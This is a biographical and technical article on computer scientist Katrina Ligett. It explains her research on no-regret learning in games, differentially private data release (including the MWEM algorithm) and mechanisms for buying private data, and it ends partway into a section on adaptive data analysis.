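# Katrina Ligett: a career in privacy, game theory and data governance

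## Education and the Carnegie Mellon doctorate, to 2009

Katrina Ligett is an Israeli-American computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Her research covers data privacy, algorithmic fairness, machine learning theory and algorithmic game theory, which studies how systems such as online auctions or road networks perform when all participants pursue their own interests. The Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Katrina Ligett* page lists her as a full professor and as academic director of the university's Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality.

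| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Brown University | BS, mathematics and computer science |
| 2007 | Carnegie Mellon University | MS, computer science |
| 2009 | Carnegie Mellon University | PhD, computer science |
| 2009–2011 | Cornell University | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 2011–2017 | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Assistant professor |
| Current | Hebrew University of Jerusalem | Professor |

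Ligett earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. According to Hebrew University's *Katrina Ligett* page, she completed it in summer 2009, with the learning theorist Avrim Blum as her advisor, and moved to Cornell that fall.

In high school and for a while afterward, Ligett worked in an Army Corps of Engineers laboratory in New Hampshire that studied the polar regions. The job took her to Barrow, Alaska, to study seasonal ice melt, according to *Auctions, traffic, selfishness, and data privacy* (Fesenmaier, 2011), a profile from her first year at Caltech. She went to Brown expecting to go into chemistry or physics. Then she took a computer science class, looked forward to the homework every week, and eventually switched to computer science and mathematics.

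At Carnegie Mellon she held graduate fellowships from the National Science Foundation and AT&T Labs. Her page in the dblp bibliography lists six conference papers from 2006 through 2008. Blum and Aaron Roth each co-wrote three of them. Roth, then also at Carnegie Mellon, has remained a frequent collaborator. Blum, Ligett and Roth wrote two of the 2008 papers together, one of them with a fourth author. These two papers, one on selfish behavior and one on privacy, contain most of the ideas that her later work builds on.

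### Basic terms

Differential privacy is a guarantee about an algorithm that takes in a dataset and publishes something. An algorithm $A$ satisfies it, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by the addition or removal of one person's record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

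One person's record therefore changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor is about 1.105, so a result that would appear 10% of the time without a patient's record appears at most about 11% of the time with it. Smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The guarantee limits only what the output reveals as a result of including a particular person's record, so a hospital can still publish the finding that smoking is linked to lung cancer, even though people can infer something about every smoker from it.

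A counting query is a request for the fraction of people in a dataset who have some property, such as the share of patients who smoke and are over fifty.

Two roads into a city can illustrate the terms from game theory. One road always takes an hour. The other takes an hour if every driver uses it, half an hour if half do, and so on in proportion.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Everybody taking the second road is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switches alone to the first road still spends an hour.

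Regret is how much better a player would have done over past rounds by always using the single best action. If a driver switched between two roads for a month and averaged 50 minutes a day, but would have averaged 45 by always taking the second road, the driver's regret is five minutes a day.

The price of anarchy is the ratio between the outcome at the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome. Splitting the drivers evenly would cut the average trip from 60 minutes at the equilibrium to 45, so the price of anarchy here is 4/3.

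### Selfish play without equilibrium

Ligett's thesis is titled *A Learning Perspective on Selfish Behavior in Games* (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Katrina Ligett*). The clearest statement of that perspective is *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, a paper from STOC 2008, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. In it, Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008) question the assumption, built into the price of anarchy, that players reach a Nash equilibrium. A bound on the worst equilibrium is informative only if players reach one, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do. Finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard even with two players and full central control. A game may have many equilibria, with different players preferring different ones. If the only equilibria require players to randomize, no player has any immediate reason to keep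 to the prescribed odds.

The replacement assumption is that players who face the same game repeatedly end up with little regret. If player $i$ pays cost $c_i$, and $a^t$ is the list of everybody's actions in round $t$, the player's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(a^t) \;-\; \min_{a_i}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_i(a_i, a^t_{-i}),$$

where the second term is the average cost of the best fixed action $a_i$ against what the others actually did. The assumption asks only that this quantity shrink toward zero, or go below it, as the rounds accumulate. That is modest, because simple algorithms achieve it. Weighted majority, for example, keeps a weight for each action, lowers the weights of actions that would have done badly, and picks at random in proportion to the weights. A player needs no theory of the other players to run it.

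In *Routing Without Regret* (2010; conference version 2006), Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett had already studied when regret-minimizing drivers approach an equilibrium in traffic games. The 2008 paper drops the requirement of convergence. It defines the price of total anarchy as the worst ratio between the best possible outcome and the average outcome when every player has vanishing regret. Players at a Nash equilibrium have no regret, so the price of total anarchy is never lower than the price of anarchy, and how much higher it is depends on the game.

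| Game | Social goal | Price of anarchy | Price of total anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotelling games, $k$ sellers choosing locations | Highest sales for the worst-off seller | $(2k-2)/k$ | $(2k-2)/k$ |
| Valid games with nondecreasing social value | Highest total value | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion games, costs linear in load | Lowest total cost | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Jobs choosing between 2 identical links | Lowest maximum load | 3/2 | 3/2 |
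| Jobs choosing among $n$ identical links | Lowest maximum load | order of $\log n / \log\log n$ | at least order of $\sqrt{n}$ |

Valid games are a broad class of games with diminishing returns, in which each player earns at least as much as their presence adds to the social value. One example is a game in which cable companies decide which cities to serve.

The Hotelling result shows how a guarantee can hold without equilibrium. In the game, $k$ souvenir sellers in Paris each choose a spot every morning, and $n$ tourists each buy from the first stand they meet. Without one of the sellers, the other $k-1$ share all the sales, averaging $n/(k-1)$ each. If the missing seller returns and sets up beside a randomly chosen rival, the two split that rival's sales, so the returning seller gets at least $n/(2k-2)$ on average.

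Regret, though, compares a seller's sales with what one fixed spot would have earned over the whole season, while the rivals keep moving. Blum and colleagues handle this by pairing the days. Using Tuesday's spots on Monday makes up for whatever a seller loses by using Monday's spots on Tuesday. Some fixed spot must therefore earn at least $n/(2k-2)$ a day, and a seller with no regret does at least as well. With five sellers and 1,000 tourists, a fair share is 200 sales a day and the guarantee is 125.

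This argument does not depend on why the rivals move as they do. They can be irrational or malicious (computer scientists call such players Byzantine) and the seller still gets the 125 sales. Likewise, in valid games with nondecreasing social value, regret-minimizing players secure at least half of the best value they could have produced on their own, whatever other players join in. Ordinary price of anarchy bounds do not cover this case because they assume an equilibrium, which requires every player to act rationally. In some other games, however, Byzantine players can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

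The approach fails for the last row of the table. Suppose there are 10,000 links and 10,000 equal jobs, with the jobs divided into 200 groups of 50. In each round, one group uses link 1 while every other job has a link to itself, and the groups take turns. A job's average load is about 1.245. If it had stayed on any one of the other links, it would usually have shared with another job and had a load close to 2. So no job has any regret, yet in every round one link carries 50 jobs when the best arrangement puts one on each. Low regret controls only what a player experiences on average, which is too weak if the social goal is to minimize the worst load at each moment.

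The 2008 paper proves its bounds one class of games at a time. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, whose conference version appeared in 2009, found the common reason that so many of the old bounds carry over. Write $C(s)$ for the total cost of an outcome $s$. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

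The left side is the sum of the costs each player would incur by switching alone from their choice in $s$ to their choice in $s^*$. Let $s^*$ be the best possible outcome and $s$ a Nash equilibrium. No player gains by switching, so $C(s)$ is at most the left side, and therefore at most $\lambda C(s^*) + \mu C(s)$. Rearranging gives a price of anarchy of at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$, provided $\mu$ is below 1. For congestion games with linear costs, $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$ work, which gives a bound of 5/2.

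The argument uses equilibrium only once, to say that no player gains by switching to their action in $s^*$. Because that action is fixed, players with vanishing regret satisfy the same condition on average over time. Summing over rounds gives the same $\lambda/(1-\mu)$, plus an error that goes to zero. Any bound with a smoothness proof therefore extends to no-regret play without getting weaker. Roughgarden credits the 2008 paper with first establishing this extension for valid games. No smoothness argument can prove the old bound for $n$ links, because that bound fails for no-regret players.

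### The database privacy theorem

The privacy paper, *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy*, appeared at the same conference. In it, Blum, Ligett and Roth asked how many questions a data holder can answer about a sensitive dataset while preserving differential privacy. The fullest account is the journal version, *A Learning Theory Approach to Noninteractive Database Privacy* (Blum, Ligett and Roth, 2013).

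A single counting query is easy to answer privately. In a dataset of $n$ people, one person can change the answer by at most about $1/n$, so random noise of size about $1/(\varepsilon n)$ hides any individual. But privacy losses add up across queries. To answer $k$ queries this way at a total privacy level of $\varepsilon$, the data holder must allot only $\varepsilon/k$ to each, and the noise on each answer grows to about $k/(\varepsilon n)$.

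Suppose the dataset covers 10 million people, each with 20 yes/no attributes, and analysts want answers to a trillion counting queries at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Then $\varepsilon n$ is one million, and the noise on each answer has a typical size of $10^{12}/10^{6}$, or one million, while the true answers lie between 0 and 1.

The 2008 method publishes a single synthetic dataset that analysts can use for all their questions. Its artificial records give similar answers to those from the real data on the chosen queries.

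The proof first shows that a small dataset can give nearly the same answers as a large one. If $m$ records are drawn at random from the real data, the chance that the sample's answer to any one query is off by more than $\alpha$ is at most $2e^{-2m\alpha^2}$. The chance that at least one of $k$ queries is off by that much is at most $k$ times that bound. Once $m$ reaches $\log k/\alpha^2$, this total falls below 1, so at least one dataset of that size must answer every query to within $\alpha$. The required size does not depend on $n$. In the example, about 5,200 records are enough for an error of 7%. This argument only proves that a good small dataset exists, and publishing such a sample would expose the people in it.

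The mechanism then considers every possible dataset of $m$ records, whether or not any real person matches them, and draws one at random. Good candidates get far better odds:

$$\Pr[\text{release } D'] \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon n}{2}\cdot \text{err}(D')\right),$$

where $\text{err}(D')$ is the largest gap between $D'$ and the real data on any of the $k$ queries. This is a case of the exponential mechanism, a general tool that Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. Replacing one person's record with another moves $\text{err}(D')$ by at most $1/n$, which changes each candidate's weight by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The total of all the weights can shift by the same factor, and the two together give $e^{\varepsilon}$. An appendix proves the version in which a record is added or removed, with only the constants changing.

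In the example, each extra percentage point of error cuts a candidate's odds by a factor of $e^{5000}$. That sounds decisive, but bad candidates vastly outnumber good ones. If $|X|$ is the number of possible records, there are $|X|^{m}$ candidates, and the penalty $\varepsilon n \alpha$ has to outweigh the logarithm of that number, $m \log|X|$. Putting in $m = \log k/\alpha^2$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives, up to constants,

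$$\alpha \approx \left(\frac{\log k \cdot \log |X|}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The natural logarithm of a trillion queries is about 27.6, and that of the $2^{20}$ possible records is about 13.9. Their product divided by a million has a cube root of about 0.073, an error of roughly 7%. The appendix states its bound with a factor of 8 inside the cube root, which would double the error to about 15%. Either error is small enough for some purposes, whereas adding noise separately to each answer would leave no usable answers.

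With only 20 attributes, a cruder method would do better. There are about a million possible records, and adding noise to the count of each one gives errors of perhaps one or two percent. But this noise grows with the square root of the number of possible records. At 40 attributes the noise overwhelms the data, while the estimated error of the 2008 method rises only from about 7% to 9%.

The paper also states the result as the number of people a dataset must contain. For a class $C$ of counting queries, error $\alpha$ is achievable once

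$$n \ge \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\log|X| \cdot \text{VCDIM}(C)}{\alpha^3 \varepsilon}\right),$$

where the tilde hides smaller logarithmic factors. VCDIM, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is a measure of complexity from learning theory: the largest number of records that the queries in the class can divide into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. It is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of queries. Learning theorists already knew that a sample of about $\text{VCDIM}(C)/\alpha^2$ people suffices to estimate all the queries for a whole population when privacy is no concern. Privacy therefore costs an extra factor of about $\log|X|/(\alpha\varepsilon)$. In the example that factor is about 1,900, the difference between 5,200 people and 10 million.

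Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis*, called this "beautiful work" and improved on it for queries that arrive one at a time. Earlier theory had given reason for pessimism, since Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had shown in 2003 that sufficiently accurate answers to enough arbitrary queries let an attacker reconstruct almost the whole database. The 2008 theorem is compatible with their result because it fixes the class of queries in advance and accepts a larger error. Blum and colleagues also adapt the reconstruction argument to show that some dependence on VCDIM is unavoidable. If a dataset has at most half as many people as the VCDIM of the query class, any private method must have an error of at least $1/(2(e^{\varepsilon}+1))$, which is about 24% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

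The mechanism as written is too slow to run in the example, because it has to score all of the roughly $10^{31{,}500}$ candidate datasets. The result holds, in the abstract's words, "ignoring computational constraints", and the paper ends with a faster algorithm as the main open question. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave a partly negative answer in 2009, showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that produces useful synthetic data for arbitrary classes of counting queries needs running time that grows in proportion to the number of possible records and the number of queries. In 2011 Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan extended this hardness result to queries about just two attributes at a time. These are worst-case results, so methods such as the MWEM algorithm, which Ligett later developed with Moritz Hardt and McSherry, can still do well on real data.

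The paper does give a fast method for one simple class, interval queries, which ask what fraction of values, such as incomes, fall between two limits. If the values lie on a grid of $2^d$ points, the algorithm uses noisy binary searches to cut the line into stretches that each hold about the same share of the people, then publishes artificial points spread across the stretches in the same proportions. The running time and the number of people it needs grow only polynomially in $d$, although there are about $2^{2d}$ possible queries.

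The grid is necessary because, if values can be any real number, no differentially private method can answer all interval queries with a guaranteed error below one half, however many people are in the data and however weak the privacy. The proof uses the median, which anyone could approximate by binary search if the interval answers were accurate.

If everybody in a dataset has the value 0, some number $v$ between 0 and 1 must have probability zero of being reported as the median, because there are infinitely many such numbers. If the records are then changed from 0 to $v$ one person at a time, everybody eventually has the value $v$, and a useful method must sometimes report it. At some step, changing one person's record must therefore have raised the probability of reporting $v$ from zero to something positive. Differential privacy forbids this, because it allows such a change to multiply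 the probability by at most a fixed factor, and zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

Rounding the data to a grid avoids the problem but introduces an error that depends on how fine the grid is. Ligett later returned, in Jerusalem, to the question of how much data a fine grid requires, in work on learning thresholds privately. In 2008, she and her co-authors also tried relaxing the definition of a correct answer. For queries about the fraction of points on one side of a plane, they gave an algorithm that is accurate whenever no data point is too close to the plane. It runs in polynomial time when the required distance and permitted error are fixed. It publishes a table of noisy answers from which analysts compute their own, and it produces no synthetic records.

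## Cornell and Caltech, 2009 to 2017

Ligett was a postdoctoral fellow in computer science at Cornell from fall 2009 through summer 2011. Her hosts were Éva Tardos and Robert Kleinberg, who both study algorithms and game theory. She belonged to the first cohort of Computing Innovation Fellows, a Computing Research Association program for new PhDs (Drobnis, *Microsoft Research Faculty Fellowships includes former CRA Computing Innovation Fellow*, 2013). She also held a National Science Foundation (NSF) postdoctoral fellowship in the mathematical sciences. The grants database Grantome lists it at $135,000, with a budget period from July 2010 to June 2014, well into her time at Caltech. She spent spring 2011 in Jerusalem, visiting a research group on algorithmic game theory at the Hebrew University's rationality center, which she now directs.

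### Learning that beats the equilibrium

The 2008 paper on the price of total anarchy studied the worst outcome that low-regret players could reach, which is never better than the worst equilibrium. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011), Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues instead studied one learning rule and found a game in which it leads to a far better outcome than the only equilibrium.

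Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads or tails. A player who matches the neighbor on the left gets nothing. A player who chooses heads when that neighbor chooses tails gets 1, and a player who chooses tails when that neighbor chooses heads gets a larger amount $M$, say 10. If all three choose the same side, the total payoff is zero. In every other arrangement, one player gets nothing, one gets 1 and one gets 10, so the total is 11, the highest possible.

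Every player wants to differ from the player on the left, but three people in a circle cannot all do that with only two options, so the only equilibrium requires randomizing. If the player on the left plays heads with probability $x$, tails earns $10x$ on average and heads earns $1-x$. The two are equal at $x = 1/11$, and at equilibrium all three players choose heads with that probability. They all land on the same side about 75% of the time, and the total payoff averages only about 2.7.

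The learning rule is the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time relative of the weighted majority algorithm. Each player gradually shifts toward whichever choice is currently doing better. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s probability of heads and player $i-1$ sits on the left, then

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i(1-x_i)\bigl(1-(M+1)\,x_{i-1}\bigr).$$

A player's probability of heads rises while the neighbor's is below $1/(M+1)$ and falls while it is above, but the neighbor's probability is changing too. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are close to tails, heads, tails. Player 1 matches player 3, earns almost nothing, and drifts toward heads. Player 2 then matches player 1 and drifts toward tails, so player 3 matches player 2, and so on around the circle. After six switches the players are back where they began. They never settle, but the total payoff stays close to 11 because none of the six arrangements has all three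 on the same side.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this happens whenever $M$ is at least 7, unless all three players start with the same probability of heads, in which case their probabilities stay equal and approach the equilibrium. The proof is difficult because no single quantity improves throughout. The total payoff rises while it is at or below its equilibrium level. Above that level it can fall, but the product of the terms $x_i^M(1-x_i)$ shrinks to zero, which pushes play toward points where at least one player has stopped randomizing. A separate argument then shows that play approaches the six-step cycle.

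Players who switched to their best reply one at a time would clearly follow this cycle. The theorem shows that the good outcome does not depend on such short-sighted behavior. The learning rule still matters, since someone could design a low-regret algorithm that leads to a much worse outcome.

In *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, a short follow-up from 2011, Ligett and Georgios Piliouras described the game as a proof of concept and pointed to a more familiar setting. In a standard model of price competition, firms at equilibrium earn no profit, but Uri Nadav and Piliouras had shown in 2010 that regret-minimizing firms can earn substantial profits. That outcome is worse for their customers, who are not players in the model. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the Cornell result as famous and identifies the three-player game with one already known as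 Jordan's game.

### MWEM

The main open question after the 2008 database privacy theorem was how to find a faster algorithm. In *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release*, Hardt, Ligett and McSherry (2010) presented one that people could run on real data. They called it MWEM, after the two techniques it combines, multiplicative weights and the exponential mechanism. They posted the paper in December 2010 and published it at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2012.

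MWEM keeps a synthetic dataset in the form of a weight for every possible kind of record. The weights start out equal and add up to $n$, the number of people in the real data. The algorithm then repeats three steps for $T$ rounds:

1. Use the exponential mechanism to pick a query that the synthetic data answers badly. The choice has to be private because which query is worst depends on the real records.
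2. Ask that query of the real data and add random noise of typical size $2T/\varepsilon$ to the count.
3. Raise or lower the weights of the records that the query counts, so that the synthetic answer moves toward the noisy one.

The first two steps each use $\varepsilon/2T$ of the privacy allowance, which adds up to $\varepsilon$ over all the rounds. Reweighting uses none, because it works only from the noisy measurement. If $m$ is that measurement, $q(A)$ is the synthetic answer, and $q(x)$ is 1 for records the query counts and 0 for others, the new weights satisfy

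$$A_{\text{new}}(x) \propto A(x)\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{q(x)\,(m-q(A))}{2n}\right).$$

Suppose 100 people fall into four categories, with true counts of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The synthetic data starts with 25 in each. The algorithm picks the query "how many people are in the first two categories?", for which the synthetic answer is 50 and the true answer is 70. The noisy measurement is 68, which is 18 more than the synthetic answer, so the algorithm multiplies the first two weights by $e^{18/200}$, or about 1.094, making them 27.35 each. It then scales all four weights so that they total 100, which leaves about 26.1 in each of the first two categories and 23.9 in each of the others. The synthetic answer rises from 50 to about 52.2.

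That is a small step, but the algorithm can reuse the measurement without looking at the real data again. A second update with the same 68 raises the answer to about 54.2. Hardt and colleagues reused all earlier measurements this way in their experiments. Repeating the update cannot separate the first category from the second, though, because the query counts them together. Separating them takes another query, such as one about the first and third categories.

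More rounds correct more errors, but each measurement gets noisier. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in this example has a typical size of 2 if there is one round and 20 if there are ten, enough to swamp the differences among 100 people. With $|D|$ possible records and $|Q|$ queries, the paper bounds the largest error in any count by

$$2n\sqrt{\frac{\log|D|}{T}}+\frac{10\,T\log|Q|}{\varepsilon}.$$

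The first term falls as $T$ grows and the second rises. Choosing $T$ to balance them, and dividing by $n$ to turn counts into fractions, gives the same cube-root error as the 2008 theorem, up to constants. But MWEM is faster than the 2008 mechanism. For data with 20 yes/no attributes, it keeps about a million weights, whereas the 2008 mechanism had to score an astronomical number of candidate datasets. The running time of MWEM's basic version still grows in proportion to the number of possible records, which doubles with each added attribute.

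Hardt and colleagues tested it on three tasks that earlier researchers had used:

- For queries about ranges of values, such as ages or hours worked, they compared MWEM with a theoretical lower limit on the error of the matrix mechanism, a family that covered every previously implemented method. When $\varepsilon$ was small enough, MWEM beat this limit on all four datasets, often by more than a factor of ten and sometimes by nearly a thousand.
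- For tables of yes/no attributes, they used statistical datasets of 70 to 21,574 records. MWEM generally fit the data better than an improved version of a 2007 method that measures everything with equal accuracy. On several small datasets it often came close to the fit that statisticians accepted with no privacy at all.
- For tables built from eight attributes of a census dataset, its average error was about a quarter of the best earlier result at $\varepsilon = 1$. Its maximum error was about the same as the best earlier one.

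Careful selection does not always help. On a survey of long-term care, when the goal was to preserve only two-attribute tables and $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.1, there was enough data to measure everything, and the older method was much more competitive. The range-query results also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because they use the best of four values of $T$ for each case. Choosing $T$ by comparing results with the real data can reveal information that the stated $\varepsilon$ does not cover.

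The paper also describes a version that handles unrelated groups of attributes separately. On artificial data with 1,000 independent attributes, MWEM's own computations took 19 seconds on a 48-processor machine. Independent attributes are the easiest case for this version, and it saves no computation when all the attributes are linked.

Newer methods have overtaken MWEM in accuracy while keeping its loop. *AIM* (McKenna, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 2019 variant that replaces the explicit weights with a more compact statistical model. It measures whole tables of counts at once and chooses them by weighing the likely improvement against the noise. This refines a rule of thumb from the MWEM paper, which penalized a table for each cell it contained. In the paper's tests, AIM's error was on average 1.6 times lower than that of the next best method.

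Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues report in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) that this family of methods still dominates private synthetic data for tables. *PRISMA* (2026), a system for synthetic data from cars, uses AIM because AIM performed best in a recent benchmark. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) calculates the privacy loss more precisely, which reduces AIM's error by another 3% on average.

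MWEM's selection step normally checks every query in every round. *Fast-MWEM* (Haris, Choi and Laksanawisit, 2026) speeds up this step by cutting the expected number of checks per round to roughly the square root of the number of queries, or about a thousand checks for a million queries. The amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

### The Caltech post

Ligett joined Caltech in 2011 as an assistant professor of computer science and economics. She told Fesenmaier that Caltech appealed to her partly because it wanted researchers who worked specifically between the two fields, and that there were few places "where computer scientists and economists actually talk to each other". Economists had studied equilibria extensively, she said, but had done relatively little work on how hard they are to compute, a question computer scientists have good tools to address.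 *Finding any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium is Hard*, which she wrote in 2015 with her postdoc Siddharth Barman, concerns a looser kind of equilibrium that low-regret play leads to.

In May 2013 the NSF gave Ligett a CAREER award, its most prestigious award for junior faculty, for a five-year project called "The Value of Privacy" (Pourbahrami, 2013, *Professor Ligett Receives NSF CAREER Award*). In June she and Michael Schapira of the Hebrew University were among seven new Microsoft Research Faculty Fellows, chosen from four regions. Microsoft cited her theoretical work on data privacy and individual incentives, and described the fellowship as a way to free new professors from constant grant writing.

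### Paying people for private data

By then Ligett had been working with Aaron Roth on how a researcher could pay people for sensitive information. Suppose a researcher wants to know how common an embarrassing illness is. People who have it may want more money to take part. If the researcher offers everyone $20, most of those who accept will be healthy, and the estimate will be too low. If the researcher asks people to name their price, the price can reveal whether they are ill, because someone who demands $500 probably has the illness.

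Arpita Ghosh and Roth had proved that if privacy costs can be related to the data in any way, no survey that asks people to report those costs can both guarantee a useful estimate and ensure that nobody loses by taking part.

In *Take it or Leave it*, Ligett and Roth (2012) avoid asking people to report their costs. Their surveyor stops random passersby on a street corner and offers each a fixed price. If too few accept, the surveyor approaches a new group with a slightly higher offer, and repeats this until almost everyone in a group accepts. The surveyor then uses only that group's answers and adds noise to the result. Because few people in the final group refused, their absence can barely distort the estimate. Observers learn how many people the surveyor approached, the prices, and a noisy count of how many accepted the last offer, so one person's decision has little effect on what they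 see.

For an estimate within 10 percentage points, the first group has 10,000 people and the surveyor stops at about 99% acceptance. With no privacy and no refusals, about a hundred people would be enough for the same two-in-three chance of success. Ligett and Roth did not try to find the smallest workable numbers. They compared their surveyor's expected cost with that of a surveyor who knows everyone's privacy costs but must offer everyone the same price. For a given accuracy, their surveyor pays a fixed extra amount plus a multiple of the other surveyor's cost, and that multiple grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the price needed.

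The method gets around the earlier impossibility result by weakening the promise that nobody loses. Passersby can refuse the offer but cannot avoid hearing it. If mainly sick people refuse $100, a refusal suggests that the person is sick, and that person gets no compensation. Ligett and Roth named the part that makes the offers the "Harassment Mechanism". They argue that the concession is realistic, since surveyors approach people in public. Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao later proved the impossibility result under much weaker assumptions, so some concession of this kind is harder to avoid.

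Ligett and Roth also had to change how the model counts privacy costs. Differential privacy protects everyone equally, whether or not they take part. If a person's cost depended only on $\varepsilon$, it would be the same either way, so the person would take part for one cent. In Ligett and Roth's model, people who decline bear no cost from the later calculation on the participants' medical answers.

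The method needs random access to the population but no prior knowledge of people's privacy costs. Its main remaining assumption is that the surveyor can check the answers, for instance with documents or a blood test. Without checks, differential privacy ensures only that a participant can gain very little by lying.

Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues drop that assumption in *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014). They build on peer prediction, a 2005 method that pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's. It works when people's own situations affect what they expect of others. Suppose people with the illness expect 30% of others to have it, while people without it expect 20%. The surveyor treats a "yes" as a forecast of 30% and a "no" as a forecast of 20%, and pays more for a more accurate forecast. Under the paper's basic formula, a sick person expects a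 payment of 0.58 for telling the truth and 0.56 for lying. The surveyor then rescales the payments so that telling the truth covers the person's privacy cost and lying earns zero or less on average.

The original version compares each person's answer with one other person's, so a payment can reveal what the other person said. Ghosh and colleagues compare each answer with a noisy average of everyone else's. To reward honesty, each person's payment has to depend strongly on their own answer, so it must stay secret. The guarantee therefore covers the published estimate and the payments to everybody else.

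For this approach, the surveyor must know how people's expectations depend on their own answers and have a rough upper bound on most people's privacy costs, but doesn't need to know how those costs relate to the illness. If the two expectations differ by 10 percentage points, as in the example, the proof also requires more than 95% of people to take part honestly.

Honesty is also only an equilibrium, meaning that it is each person's best choice if almost everyone else is honest. *A Survey of Data Pricing for Data Marketplaces* (2023), which presents peer prediction as a way for data brokers to handle answers they cannot check, overstates the theorem by describing the mechanism as guaranteeing truthful reports. Ligett's work at Cornell gives a reason not to assume that people will reach the honest equilibrium. She returned to the problem in 2016 with Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck, in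 a paper on making truth-telling the focal choice in peer prediction.

More surprisingly, the total paid for privacy need not grow with the number of participants. With more participants, each answer affects the result less, so the surveyor can use a smaller $\varepsilon$ and still reach the same accuracy. If privacy costs are proportional to $\varepsilon$, the payment per person falls like $1/n$ and the total stays about the same. Under a different model, in which people care about how much the published results would change an observer's beliefs about them, the payment per person falls like $1/n^2$, so doubling the number of participants halves the bound on the total, which approaches zero as the survey grows. These totals exclude the cost of contacting people, which would grow with the survey.

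### Doctoral students

Ligett worked on related problems with two of her doctoral students at Caltech, Rachel Cummings and Juba Ziani. In 2015 the three of them, with Roth and Steven Wu, published *Accuracy for Sale*, about buying data of a required accuracy.

According to Hebrew University, Rachel Cummings received Caltech's Amori Doctoral Prize and an honorable mention for the dissertation award of SIGecom, the Association for Computing Machinery's group on economics and computation. According to her Columbia University page, she is now an associate professor of industrial engineering and operations research there and has served on the US Census Scientific Advisory Committee.

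Ziani, whom Ligett and Adam Wierman co-advised, finished in 2019 and won Caltech's Bhansali Family Doctoral Prize in Computer Science. He is now an assistant professor at Georgia Tech, where his research includes differential privacy and markets for data.

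## The Hebrew University: research, students and current posts

Ligett moved to Jerusalem in stages, becoming a member of the Federmann Center for the Study of Rationality in 2016 before her Caltech appointment ended in 2017. An undated profile, *Prof. Katrina Ligett*, lists her as an associate professor in Jerusalem and a visiting associate at Caltech. A Hebrew University page from 2019 or later still lists her as an associate professor. She is now a full professor in the School of Computer Science and Engineering.

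The rationality center brings together researchers from fields such as economics, mathematics, psychology and computer science to study how people make decisions, with game theory as a common language. Ligett became its academic director in 2023. Hebrew University also gives dates for her other main posts:

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | Head of MATAR, an undergraduate program on technology, society and networks |
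| 2018–present | Associate editor, *Transactions on Economics and Computation* |
| 2019–2023 | Secretary-treasurer of SIGecom |
| 2020–present | Advisory board of OpenDP, a Harvard project that builds open-source software for differential privacy |
| 2021 | Program co-chair, International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory |
| 2021 | Program chair, Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) |
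| 2021–present | Editorial board, *TheoretiCS* |
| 2025–present | Co-chair of the FORC steering committee |

In spring 2019 she co-organized a semester on data privacy at the Simons Institute, a center for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. She is a principal investigator in the Simons Foundation's collaboration on the theory of algorithmic fairness.

Much of her research in Jerusalem is joint work with students. Moshe Shenfeld finished a master's degree with her and stayed on. She advises Etam Benger and co-advises Tomer Shoham with Yosef Rinott. Yahav Bechavod is a former master's student. On *Katrina Ligett's Homepage*, she describes a new course, Applied Data Privacy, which she developed with Shenfeld and Shoham. The dblp bibliography lists two 2025 papers on private statistics that she wrote with Shoham. One is about ratios, and the other, also written with Shenfeld and Noa Velner-Harris,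 is about confidence intervals.

### Adaptive data analysis

Researchers usually choose some of their questions after seeing earlier results, which can lead to badly wrong conclusions.

Suppose a researcher has records on 1,000 people, half of whom have a disease, and each record includes 1,000 yes/no attributes unrelated to the disease. By chance, each attribute will match the disease status slightly more or less than half the time, usually by a percentage point or two. The researcher measures how often each attribute matches, reverses those that match less than half the time, and predicts the disease by majority vote. The vote is right about 79% of the time on the same 1,000 people, but 50% of the time on anybody else.

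The last answer is off by 29 percentage points mainly because the researcher based the question on the earlier answers, and so on chance features of the sample. If the researcher had instead fixed all 1,001 questions in advance, a standard bound would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every answer from the sample was within about 7 percentage points of the truth.

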